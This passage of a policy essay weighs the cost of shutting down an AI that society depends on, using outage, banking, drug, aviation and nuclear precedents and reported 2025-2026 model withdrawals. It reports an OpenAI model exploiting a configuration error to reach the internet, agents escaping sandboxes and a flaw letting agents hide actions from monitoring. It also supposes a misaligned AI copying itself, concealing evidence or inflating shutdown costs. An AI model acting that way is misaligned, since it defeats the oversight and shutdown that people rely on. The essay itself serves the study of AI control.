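In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, a company that models and insures computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion directly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, so the disruption to airlines and hospitals lasted much longer. The failure came without warning, whereas a government planning to shut down an AI might be able to give hospitals a few hours' notice.

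Nobody has experienced a long failure of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, so its cost can only be estimated. A study for the American standards agency, NIST (2020), considered a thirty-day outage that also disabled the Russian, European and Chinese equivalents. The researchers consulted nearly 200 experts on how particular industries use GPS and what they would do without it. They estimated that the United States would lose about $1 billion a day, and up to 50% more if the outage lasted for several weeks of the spring planting season, because many farmers steer their machinery by satellite.

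GPS is used in 14 of the 16 industries that the American government classes as critical, yet RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, puts the loss from an outage at only about 1.8% of what the economy produces each day. Over thirty days, that is roughly 0.15% of a year's output. The true loss would probably be larger. As RNTF points out, the study covered only ten sectors and left out defence. It also mostly chose industries that need the precision of GPS over those that use it for convenience. Some of the damage would also grow as the outage went on, because telephone networks can keep accurate time for a while without the satellites but gradually drift.

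NIST found that shipping had gained almost nothing from GPS, because sailors already had adequate ways to navigate, including a radio system called Loran. But the United States later switched Loran off. A GPS outage would now cost shipping and boating around $10 billion, according to ExecutiveGov (2019), which is about a third of the total for all industries. So if we measure a system's usefulness by how much better it is than the one it replaced, we can also underestimate the cost of losing it. The hospital's AI may have been only slightly better than three clerks with a wall chart, but once the clerks and the chart are gone, losing the AI costs the hospital far more than it gained by buying it.

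RTI International says in *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* that the effects of a GPS outage would depend on how quickly industries could go back to their earlier technology. It also says the loss would far exceed the cost of building a backup.

### Why AI may be harder to replace than gas

When Germany lost its supply of Russian gas, nearly everything else in the country still worked. When BASF needed ammonia from abroad, it could phone a supplier, pay by bank transfer and have it shipped. If a country ran its banks, freight and electricity on the same AI models, switching them off would also take away the services it needed to adapt.

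Papernot's warning about cutting off computing power is strongest here, because the cut would also stop legitimate functions that people could have used to cope. A haulier might have planned its routes with a different model, but it can't if that model has lost its data centre too. Thierry Poibeau, an AI researcher quoted by NDTV, says that AI comes from an enormous number of companies and that nobody controls it as a whole. That makes a complete blackout less likely. If only one developer's models went off, its customers could turn to a rival, much as Germany turned to Norway.

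A rival AI company might be unable to take on the users who switched to it. Gas producers could not expand quickly in 2022, and Europe got its extra liquefied gas by outbidding other buyers at extremely high prices. AI companies would likewise need spare computing capacity to take on millions of new users at once. If the rival's models had the same fault as the ones people had just shut down, switching to them would bring back the danger.

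Lost skills are a harder problem. Substitution generally gets easier with time. Moll and colleagues describe a German glassmaker that switched its furnaces from gas to fuel oil, a change it could hardly have made overnight. But the glassmaker still employed people who knew how to make glass. If the example country's last human dispatcher retired eight years ago, the country has to train new ones, perhaps with nobody left to teach them. Time would help the country recover after the shutdown, but the longer it had depended on the AI, the worse its starting position would be.

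People also cannot store AI the way Germany stored gas, though they can store some of what it produces. A hospital could print next week's operating schedule every evening and work from the paper if the system stopped, but a grid operator cannot print next week's dispatch decisions, because they depend on how much electricity people are using at the time. Germany was also lucky with timing, since a stop in spring would have left industry half a year to prepare for the heating season, whereas people cannot choose when an AI's misalignment will become apparent.

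In some ways AI is easier to do without. Until recently people did most of its work, and countries have coped with the loss of other large systems, as Japan did when its nuclear reactors stopped. Switching off an AI also leaves the equipment intact, unlike the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream pipelines in September 2022. A government that stopped an AI on a false alarm could therefore start it again, perhaps within hours. If most alarms were false, most shutdowns would be short, and the cost of a year without AI would usually overstate the cost of acting on a warning.

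### When "collapse" would be the right word

A society can become much poorer without collapsing. Even if Germany had lost 12% of its output, it would still have had a government, a power supply and hospitals. A society collapses if essential services fail and people run out of what they need to survive and make repairs before they can restore those services.

The harm from a shutdown depends largely on how soon engineers can restore a basic electricity supply by hand. Suppose a hospital's generators have fuel for four days. If the engineers need three days, the shutdown is a frightening emergency. If they need ten, patients on ventilators will die, water pumps may stop, and refrigerated medicines may spoil. The engineers could provide a more limited service than the AI did, such as supplying each district for six hours a day while keeping hospitals connected throughout. A collapse would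 happen only if the staff couldn't provide even this reduced service, or couldn't do it soon enough.

Repairing each service would also have to depend on the others. If power, freight or payments can restart without the other two, people can begin with that one and use it to restore the rest. Otherwise, repair crews may be stuck waiting for each other even if they all know how to do their own jobs.

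Finally, outside help would have to be unavailable or too slow. Germany got through the winter largely on other countries' gas, and a single country that stopped its AI might borrow dispatchers and generators from its neighbours. If every country used the same models and stopped them on the same day, the neighbours would need those dispatchers and generators themselves.

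## What happened when AI models in use were withdrawn?

The most direct evidence about C comes from people who have lost an AI they were using. Four prominent withdrawals have taken place since August 2025. The American government ordered two, and OpenAI chose to make the other two.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. A few days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running.

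Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Americans lost access because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company could cut off access quickly, but not selectively. If it had been able to tell its users apart, it could have obeyed the same order without cutting off the Americans, so being unable to shut down a model selectively can raise C.

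The letter did not describe the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might help people find weaknesses in software. Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic had just lost its newest product, so its account may not be impartial. But the government gave the company no clear reason for the order, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

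Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard would stop practically all new releases. If Anthropic has the facts right, the jailbreak doesn't show that its model is especially dangerous, because all models share the flaw. Anthropic complied anyway, and added that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

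The coverage forecasts trouble, but actual harm is hard to find in it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* pictured the tech world "scrambling". The National Law Review warned that companies might face interruptions and told them to look for any internal tools that used the two models. It added that they might have to check their customer contracts and industry rules before switching to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8.

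One would expect the withdrawal to have caused little harm, because the models were only days old and nearly everyone could go back to what they had used the week before. The number of users is therefore almost no guide to how much people depended on them. Still, The National Law Review's main concern was software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company with such software could have come to rely on Fable 5 within days without anyone deciding that it should.

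The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, Zafar reports, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. It lifted the controls on both on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports an absence of 18 days, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". Officials had first restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for users they approved. They seem to have worried more about who was using the models than about what the models might do by themselves.

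### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude was much more established at the Pentagon. It was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and in March 2026 it was still the only one on them, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Staff used it to sift intelligence reports and write software. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir that the military uses to organise intelligence and identify targets.

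The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a penalty the government had usually kept for firms from hostile countries. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), his undersecretary Emil Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at that moment. Military Times dates the formal designation to 3 March, while CBS News dates it to 5 March, which matches the Pentagon statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

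An internal Pentagon memo of 6 March, obtained by CBS News, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them on Pentagon work. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative.

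That exemption is reasonable in a contract dispute. With a misaligned AI, it would be nearly the opposite of what is needed, because it would leave the AI running where people depend on it most, and those are often the places where it could do the most damage.

The deadline is odd for a similar reason. Davies wrote that adversaries could exploit weaknesses with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", yet the memo allowed the products to stay in use for another six months. Officials may have thought a catastrophe in that time was unlikely, or that stopping at once would do more harm. The stated danger may also never have been the real reason. A federal court in California later found that one version of the designation was retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

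Giving notice can nevertheless be the right choice. Suppose the example country could reduce the harm of a full shutdown from 40 to 15 by spending six months training dispatchers and restoring old software. If it gets through those months safely, it should then stop the AI if the remaining risk is above 15%, where before it would have needed 40%. During the six months, though, it has no protection. Let q be the probability of a catastrophe in that time. If the losses do not add together, the expected harm of a phase-out is

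100q + 15(1 − q)

This is less than the 40 lost by stopping today if q is below about 29%. A government that expected disaster within weeks could not use this method, however much it would reduce the losses from a shutdown.

The Pentagon had a strong reason not to give up Claude immediately over a disagreement about contract terms. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the military kept using Claude in the war. A source told CBS News that the military mainly used it to find patterns in large numbers of intelligence reports and summarise them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis.

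Many users did not want to give up Claude. According to a Reuters report in Military Times, staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to prolong the phase-out in the hope of a settlement. A contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Other staff complied because, as one official put it, nobody wanted to end a career over it. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. As Sourbut had predicted, people who stood to lose from the unplugging fought it, but they only slowed it down.

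Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon claims to have been faster. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

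A BBC report of 5 October, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, quotes a Pentagon official who said the department had now stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and described it as part of Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly.

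Both accounts could be true if Claude had already left Maven but was still in use elsewhere, since the sources did not clearly say when it left. Both sides had an interest in the matter, as Michael was defending his own policy and the BBC's sources included contractors who work on military AI. The Pentagon did not announce that it had finished removing Claude until the BBC asked about continuing use, which makes the earlier assurances a little harder to trust. Claude was most likely out of nearly all classified work by early October, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement and a month after the memo's deadline. Some use may have remained even then. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out only "war activities", supply chain activities and the tasks Anthropic refuses, according to the partisan blog Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A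 Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Seven months is still much less than 12 to 18. As with German gas, the change was easier than people close to the work expected, at least in speed. It is less certain whether the replacements are as good as Claude. The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster. Another US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That official mostly blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where users cannot build agents, so the comparison does not measure what the military lost by giving up Claude.

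Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. If the Pentagon now keeps several suppliers ready to use, it could drop any one of them more easily next time.

The legal fight continues. Anthropic won in California in August, but the government had made a second designation under a different law. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that one by two votes to one, ABC News reported on 25 September in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the judges cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The judges also relied on the company's ability to influence the model through training and updates, so the fear was mainly of Anthropic rather than Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing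 on 13 October and says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government was still opposing that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

### GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the previous standard model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu without warning. OpenAI considered GPT-5 better and wanted to spare users a confusing choice of models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so businesses did not have to change products they had built on the model.

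The protest came from ordinary users. Some had built their work habits around the old model, while others missed its warmth and spoke of losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying customers, and they had it within a week. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much some people cared about the model.

GPT-4o's users had a substitute that could do nearly everything the old model did, yet they quickly forced OpenAI to reverse its decision. Sourbut's guess that emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need therefore looks reasonable. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for convenience and lost little by restoring it. A company that had withdrawn a model because it was dangerous would have had a reason to refuse, and could have explained that reason to its customers.

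OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Some users protested again, but the company did not reverse its decision. It said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure may understate users' attachment, because people on the free version had been unable to choose GPT-4o since the previous August. At ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Even so, OpenAI found the model far easier to remove once most users had left it.

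### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also paused "internal inference", meaning it stopped running those models internally. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that the pause, the company's second in three months, followed news that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites.

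Customers seem to have kept their service during the September pause. OpenAI spoke of stopping training and internal work, and its previous pause had not interrupted customers' service either. tbreak reported in August that OpenAI's computers in the United Arab Emirates kept answering customers' requests while training stopped. The harm therefore fell mostly on OpenAI's own research.

Even that harm may have been modest, judging by what happened over the summer. OpenAI wrote that its earlier pause "did not halt all research". After it restricted its Astra models in August, the computing power assigned to them fell by about 59% in a week, while the amount assigned to other models rose by about 17%, making up for most of the fall, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. These figures imply that the other models were already using at least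 1.7 times as much computing power as Astra, so OpenAI was holding back a minority of its work and had plenty of other uses for the machines.

OpenAI used the September pause in training to test its defences. It set teams of AI agents to break out of their closed environments, and they succeeded in moving between systems, reaching the live internet and communicating with agents they should not have been able to contact. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a separate review, METR, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations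 it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, The Straits Times reports.

OpenAI did stop after its model got out, which counts against the bleakest version of Shlegeris's prediction and against the claim that companies explain every incident away. But it resumed within two weeks, and the remedies it described were mostly stronger containment and better monitoring. If the problem is what the model is trying to do, stronger containment makes it safer to use but does not fix the problem. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge had described OpenAI's August announcement as "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak, and questioned how well a company's own precautions can work without government supervision. Her question also applies to September, because OpenAI decided when it was safe to resume even though it gained from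 resuming.

### How dependence and substitutes affected the outcome

| Withdrawal | How much users depended on it | What they used instead | Time taken to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Little, as the models were days old | Older Claude models | Hours | Back after 18 days |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Heavily, for intelligence work in wartime | OpenAI, Google and xAI models, sometimes Excel | About seven months | Still excluded, with the case in court |
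| GPT-4o | Mostly through habit and attachment | GPT-5 | Immediate in 2025, two weeks' notice in 2026 | Restored within days, retired six months later |
| OpenAI's most capable models, inside the company | For research progress | Other models and projects | Not disclosed | Resumed after 11 days |

The two Claude cases are the most useful to compare because the same government acted against the same company within four months. It cut the public off from Fable 5 in an evening but gave its own soldiers half a year to stop using Claude. Dependence explains much of the difference, and self-interest may too. A government may be quite willing to switch off AI that somebody else depends on. The Commerce Department's order mainly affected other people, while the Pentagon would itself have been harmed by an abrupt stop.

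Only OpenAI's September pause was a response to AI misbehaviour, and the public could lose almost nothing from it. The Pentagon did depend on its AI, but its complaint was about Anthropic's rules. The objection about hollow options concerns a society that depends on an AI that is misbehaving, and nobody has yet had to decide whether to shut down an AI in that situation.

In each case, people who lost one AI could also turn to another. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude. If the rival models had the same fault, people would have to do the work themselves. In these four cases, the only people reported to have done that are the Pentagon staff who went back to Excel.

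## Have governments stopped other systems they depended on?

Governments have more experience of stopping banks, medicines, aircraft and power stations than of stopping AI. In each field, officials have had to decide what to do about something dangerous that people relied on. The Swiss government, American prosecutors and the American drug regulator held back from using powers they had. Aviation regulators grounded an airliner model, and Japan shut down its nuclear reactors.

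### Credit Suisse

After rescuing failing banks with public money in 2008, governments wanted a way to let the next one fail. They agreed that every very large bank should have a resolution plan, which sets out how to restructure the bank or wind it up at the expense of its owners and lenders. *The failure of a global systemically important bank* (2024) describes the failure of Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, as the first serious test of these arrangements.

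Credit Suisse's customers had lost trust in the bank after years of losses and scandals. They withdrew about 130 billion francs between October and late December 2022, and the run resumed on 15 March 2023. By then the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had been preparing a restructuring for months. It would have wiped out the shareholders' stakes, turned some of the bank's bonds into shares and replaced the chairman. According to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), this would have added about 73 billion francs to the bank's capital. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) confirms that the plan was ready to sign on the evening of 18 March. The next day the government instead announced that UBS, Switzerland's other global bank, would take over Credit Suisse with the help of public loans and guarantees.

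BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, feared the economic fallout and did not want Switzerland to experiment as the first country to close a global bank. According to FINMA, nobody had ever restructured a bank of this size by official order, and customers might have kept leaving. Officials preferred a merger because, if it failed, the bonds that protected other creditors would still be intact, whereas a failed restructuring would leave only bankruptcy.

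Their fear was reasonable, though nobody can know whether it was correct. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, found no material obstacle to the restructuring. Foreign regulators had said they were ready to support it and confident that it could be done. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee reports that Swiss officials thought their foreign counterparts expected a serious financial meltdown, but that meltdown would have followed a liquidation, not a restructuring. Still, a failed restructuring would have ended in bankruptcy. Credit Suisse had also met its capital requirements while customers were leaving, so more capital might not have brought them back.

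A government can evidently have a shutdown plan ready to sign without its ministers having seriously considered it. The Swiss ministers had little time to weigh theirs. Officials had been estimating the cost of each option since January, but the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, received the figures only on 18 March, and only orally. The committee could not establish what the government would have done if the merger talks had collapsed.

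### HSBC

In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had broken American laws on money laundering and sanctions. At least $881 million in drug money had passed through its American bank. The Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended prosecution, but in December the department settled. HSBC paid about $1.92 billion and promised reforms, and prosecutors suspended the charges for five years.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs the decision from internal Treasury emails. If HSBC pleaded guilty, an American regulator would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's US charter. British regulators said that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a "global financial disaster". George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve to warn of contagion.

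As it weighed prosecuting the bank, the Justice Department asked the Treasury how doing so would affect the financial system. A Treasury official later testified that his department could not offer "any meaningful assessment". The most alarming warnings came from the bank's home country.

The staff who wrote this account were political opponents of the administration, and the committee never formally adopted it. The Justice Department had also not given them its records. Eric Holder, then attorney general, told senators in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, because charges could damage the economy. Two months later he said that banks were "not too big to jail". He later said that prosecutors had lacked evidence against the big banks, according to The Intercept (2016). A lack of evidence doesn't explain the HSBC case well, because the bank admitted the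 facts, although convicting an individual banker would have required proof of what that person knew.

Prosecutors had some reason for caution, because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after they indicted it in 2002. But in 2014 Credit Suisse and the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to American criminal charges, regulators let them keep their licences, and no financial crisis followed. This suggests that the main danger to HSBC was what regulators might do after a conviction, which the government could have settled with them beforehand. The British regulators had asked for contingency plans before any guilty plea. Their fear was probably a better reason to delay the prosecution while those plans were made than to drop it.

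### Drugs from banned factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ban imports from a foreign factory that breaks manufacturing standards. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that since 2013 the FDA has let more than 20 banned factories keep selling certain drugs in America to prevent shortages. The exemptions covered antibiotics, chemotherapy and anti-seizure drugs. After the FDA banned a Sun Pharma factory in Halol, India, in late 2022, it exempted more than a dozen of the factory's drugs. Inspectors later returned and found dirty equipment and impurities in injectable medicines. The FDA kept the ban but still let exempted drugs in.

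Shortages are a real danger. Intas, another Indian company, made about half of America's supply of the cancer drug cisplatin. When it stopped production after a damning FDA inspection, hospitals had to ration the drug in 2023. A patient who needs cisplatin may well be better off with a dose from a dirty factory than with none. But the FDA may still have been wrong to allow some of the more than 150 drugs and ingredients that ProPublica identified, since some may have been easier to replace.

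The FDA believed the exempted drugs were safe, and it required manufacturers to do extra tests and have outside consultants verify the results, ProPublica reports. But ProPublica found that the agency did not regularly test the drugs itself or actively look for signs of harm. ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints in the agency's files about exempted drugs from just three factories. A complaint does not prove that a drug caused harm, because sick people often get worse even on good medicine. Without regular testing, though, the FDA had little chance of telling which exemptions were deadly. The agency first mentioned the practice to Congress in 2024, in a single footnote, ProPublica reports.

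Like the Pentagon with its waiver for mission-critical uses of Claude, the FDA left the suspect product in use where people could least do without it. The exemptions may also have prolonged the dependence. A banned factory could keep selling the drugs for which it had the fewest competitors, so other manufacturers had less reason to start making them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, in an analysis that a House committee revealed a year later, the FAA estimated that without a fix the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years, or one every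 three years. A crash in the few months before the fix was ready might therefore have seemed unlikely.

Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA, one of the last to act, grounded it on 13 March and kept it out of service for 20 months.

The grounding was expensive but manageable. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft, under 2% of the world's airliners. They kept older planes in service, leased others and cancelled flights. Boeing bore much of the cost, about $20 billion.

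Airlines could have done the same after the first crash, when they had even fewer of the aircraft to replace. Other planes were easy to get, which made a grounding practical, but that was not enough to make the FAA order one. By March the evidence was stronger, and once other countries had grounded the aircraft, people would have blamed the FAA for any further crash.

### Japan's nuclear reactors

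Japan got between a quarter and 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Naoto Kan, the prime minister, then asked one especially exposed plant to close, but nobody ordered every reactor to stop at once. At other plants, operators shut down each reactor for its routine inspection, due about every 13 months, and then could not get official approval or local consent to restart it. Governors who opposed nuclear power only had to withhold their consent to keep these reactors off. The reactors stopped one by one until the last shut down in May 2012, which gave the country over a year to adjust.

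The first weeks were the worst, with rolling blackouts around Tokyo, partly because the earthquake had also damaged other power stations. That summer the government ordered large users in eastern Japan to cut their peak demand by 15%. Factories moved shifts to weekends, and offices turned down their lights and air conditioning. Electricity companies restarted old oil and gas plants, and imports of liquefied gas rose by about a quarter in two years. The government estimated that the extra fuel cost over 3 trillion yen a year, roughly $30 billion.

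In June 2012 Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, said that Japanese society could not survive if all the reactors stayed off, and he approved the restart of two. Both stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then managed without nuclear power for nearly two years. Noda may have been right about that summer in the region around Osaka, which had relied on nuclear power for almost half its electricity. But he was wrong that the country could not survive without it, just as the direst forecasts about Germany and Russian gas were wrong.

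But people died as a result of the shutdown. Expensive imported fuel raised electricity prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that people then used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities held 28% of the population, so the same rate across the country would mean about 4,600 deaths. They concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

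Whether the shutdown was deadlier than the accident depends on which deaths are attributed to the accident. The economists put deaths from the evacuation at roughly 1,200, and nobody had died directly from radiation. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, though some of these may have been due more to the tsunami than to the reactors. By that count, the shutdown was deadlier only if the estimate for the 21 cities holds for the rest of Japan.

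Higher prices may also be only one cause of the deaths. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), found extra deaths mainly on very hot days, and traced them to official campaigns that led people to use less air conditioning. If so, the total could be higher than Neidell and colleagues estimated. But the harm from a shutdown would also depend partly on how well officials manage it, since the government could have prevented some of these deaths by telling frail people to keep cool.

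A more basic objection is that Neidell and colleagues compared the shutdown with an accident that had already happened. Stopping the reactors could only prevent another accident, and how likely that accident had to be to justify the shutdown depends on how bad it might have been. Counting deaths alone, a shutdown that killed 4,600 people was not worth it to prevent an accident that would have killed 2,300, even if that accident was certain. But in March 2011 a government adviser had described a worst case in which people might have to leave greater Tokyo. Someone who wanted to avoid that outcome could justify the shutdown at a much lower probability.

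### What separates the two groups

| Case | Substitute | Visible harm | When the cost of stopping would fall | What officials could expect blame for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, not restructured | UBS could take it over | A bank run | When markets opened on Monday | Starting a financial crisis |
| HSBC, not prosecuted | Uncertain at short notice | Little, as laundering is secret | Possibly at once | Starting a financial crisis |
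| Banned factories, drugs exempted | Few or none for some drugs | Hard to trace to a factory | Within weeks, on patients | A drug shortage |
| 737 MAX, grounded | Other aircraft | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Over 20 months, much of it on Boeing | Another crash |
| Japan's reactors, shut down | Gas, oil and coal, plus saving | Explosions and a mass evacuation | Over years, through electricity bills | Another accident |

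Officials used their power when people had an alternative, when everyone had seen the harm, when the cost could be spread out or postponed, and when officials would be blamed for doing nothing. These five cases suggest, but do not prove, that these conditions matter. All five are well known because something went badly wrong or somebody complained, and a different selection might show a different pattern. The conditions also tend to occur together, since officials are blamed more for harm that everyone has seen, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

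Credit Suisse fits the pattern least well. The bank was visibly failing, and UBS could take over its business. But that takeover was a gentler remedy than the restructuring, so the government chose it instead. A society that depends on an AI might likewise stop it more readily if it had another system to turn to, unless a milder measure let it put off the decision.

A shutdown is easier to carry out when its harm is spread out, but that does not make it right. Death certificates in Japan don't list the price of electricity as a cause, so the officials who kept the reactors off faced little blame for deaths from cold caused by higher electricity prices. If the cold had killed as many people in a single night, officials would probably have restarted the reactors within weeks.

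In both cases where officials acted, an earlier warning had not led them to do so. The FAA had its analysts' estimate after the first crash. The company that ran Fukushima Daiichi had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, but it neither stopped the reactors nor built defences in time. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident could and should have been foreseen and prevented. These cases support the premise that convincing evidence tends to come late, although they leave out aircraft and power stations that were quietly stopped in time.

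### How a general AI shutdown would differ

Each of these decisions affected one bank, a few factories, one type of aircraft or one source of electricity, and nearly everything else kept working. The Swiss ministers arranged their emergency meetings through a messaging app, and airlines used their ordinary booking systems to move passengers to other flights. Officials in the example country could not count on tools like these if they shut the AI down completely.

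Governments might also have to act much faster to shut down an AI. Japan's nuclear reactors went offline over 14 months, and the country used that time to import fuel. A misaligned AI could use a delay that long to copy itself or do more damage.

Unlike a reactor, a bank can try to persuade the officials who regulate it. HSBC's executives went to Washington to argue against a guilty plea. A capable misaligned AI might go further and conceal the evidence against it. If officials used the same AI to estimate the harm a shutdown would cause, it could also exaggerate that harm.

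Most importantly, regulators were still there to act after the crash in Ethiopia and the accident at Fukushima. The 737 MAX and Japan's reactors give some reason to expect that governments will stop a misaligned AI, even at great expense, if the first disaster it causes is terrible but limited. But nobody will be able to stop it afterward if the first unmistakable sign of misalignment is a catastrophe from which society cannot recover.

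## Can part of the AI be shut down while the rest keeps running?

Japan took its reactors offline one at a time, and the FDA banned imports from factories but still let in some of the drugs they made. A government that distrusted its AI could also choose a partial shutdown, which would stop, slow or restrict some models, uses or permissions while the rest kept running. The argument about hollow options concerns a full shutdown, so someone could accept all of it and still reply that the government will use a partial one instead.

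### Ways to divide a shutdown

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list five ways developers could restrict a model that people are already using: barring particular users, limiting how often people can use it, removing some of its capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. They hope that having options milder than a full shutdown will make developers more willing to act as a precaution. These measures work only for models that people reach through a company's servers, because a developer can't restrict a copy that someone else has downloaded.

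A government could shut down a particular model or provider, which would stop everything that runs on it and leave everything else running. This is the easiest partial shutdown to order, because one company can usually carry it out alone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The harm depends on how many services share the model. In the example country, all four services use one family of models, so stopping the whole family would be a full shutdown.

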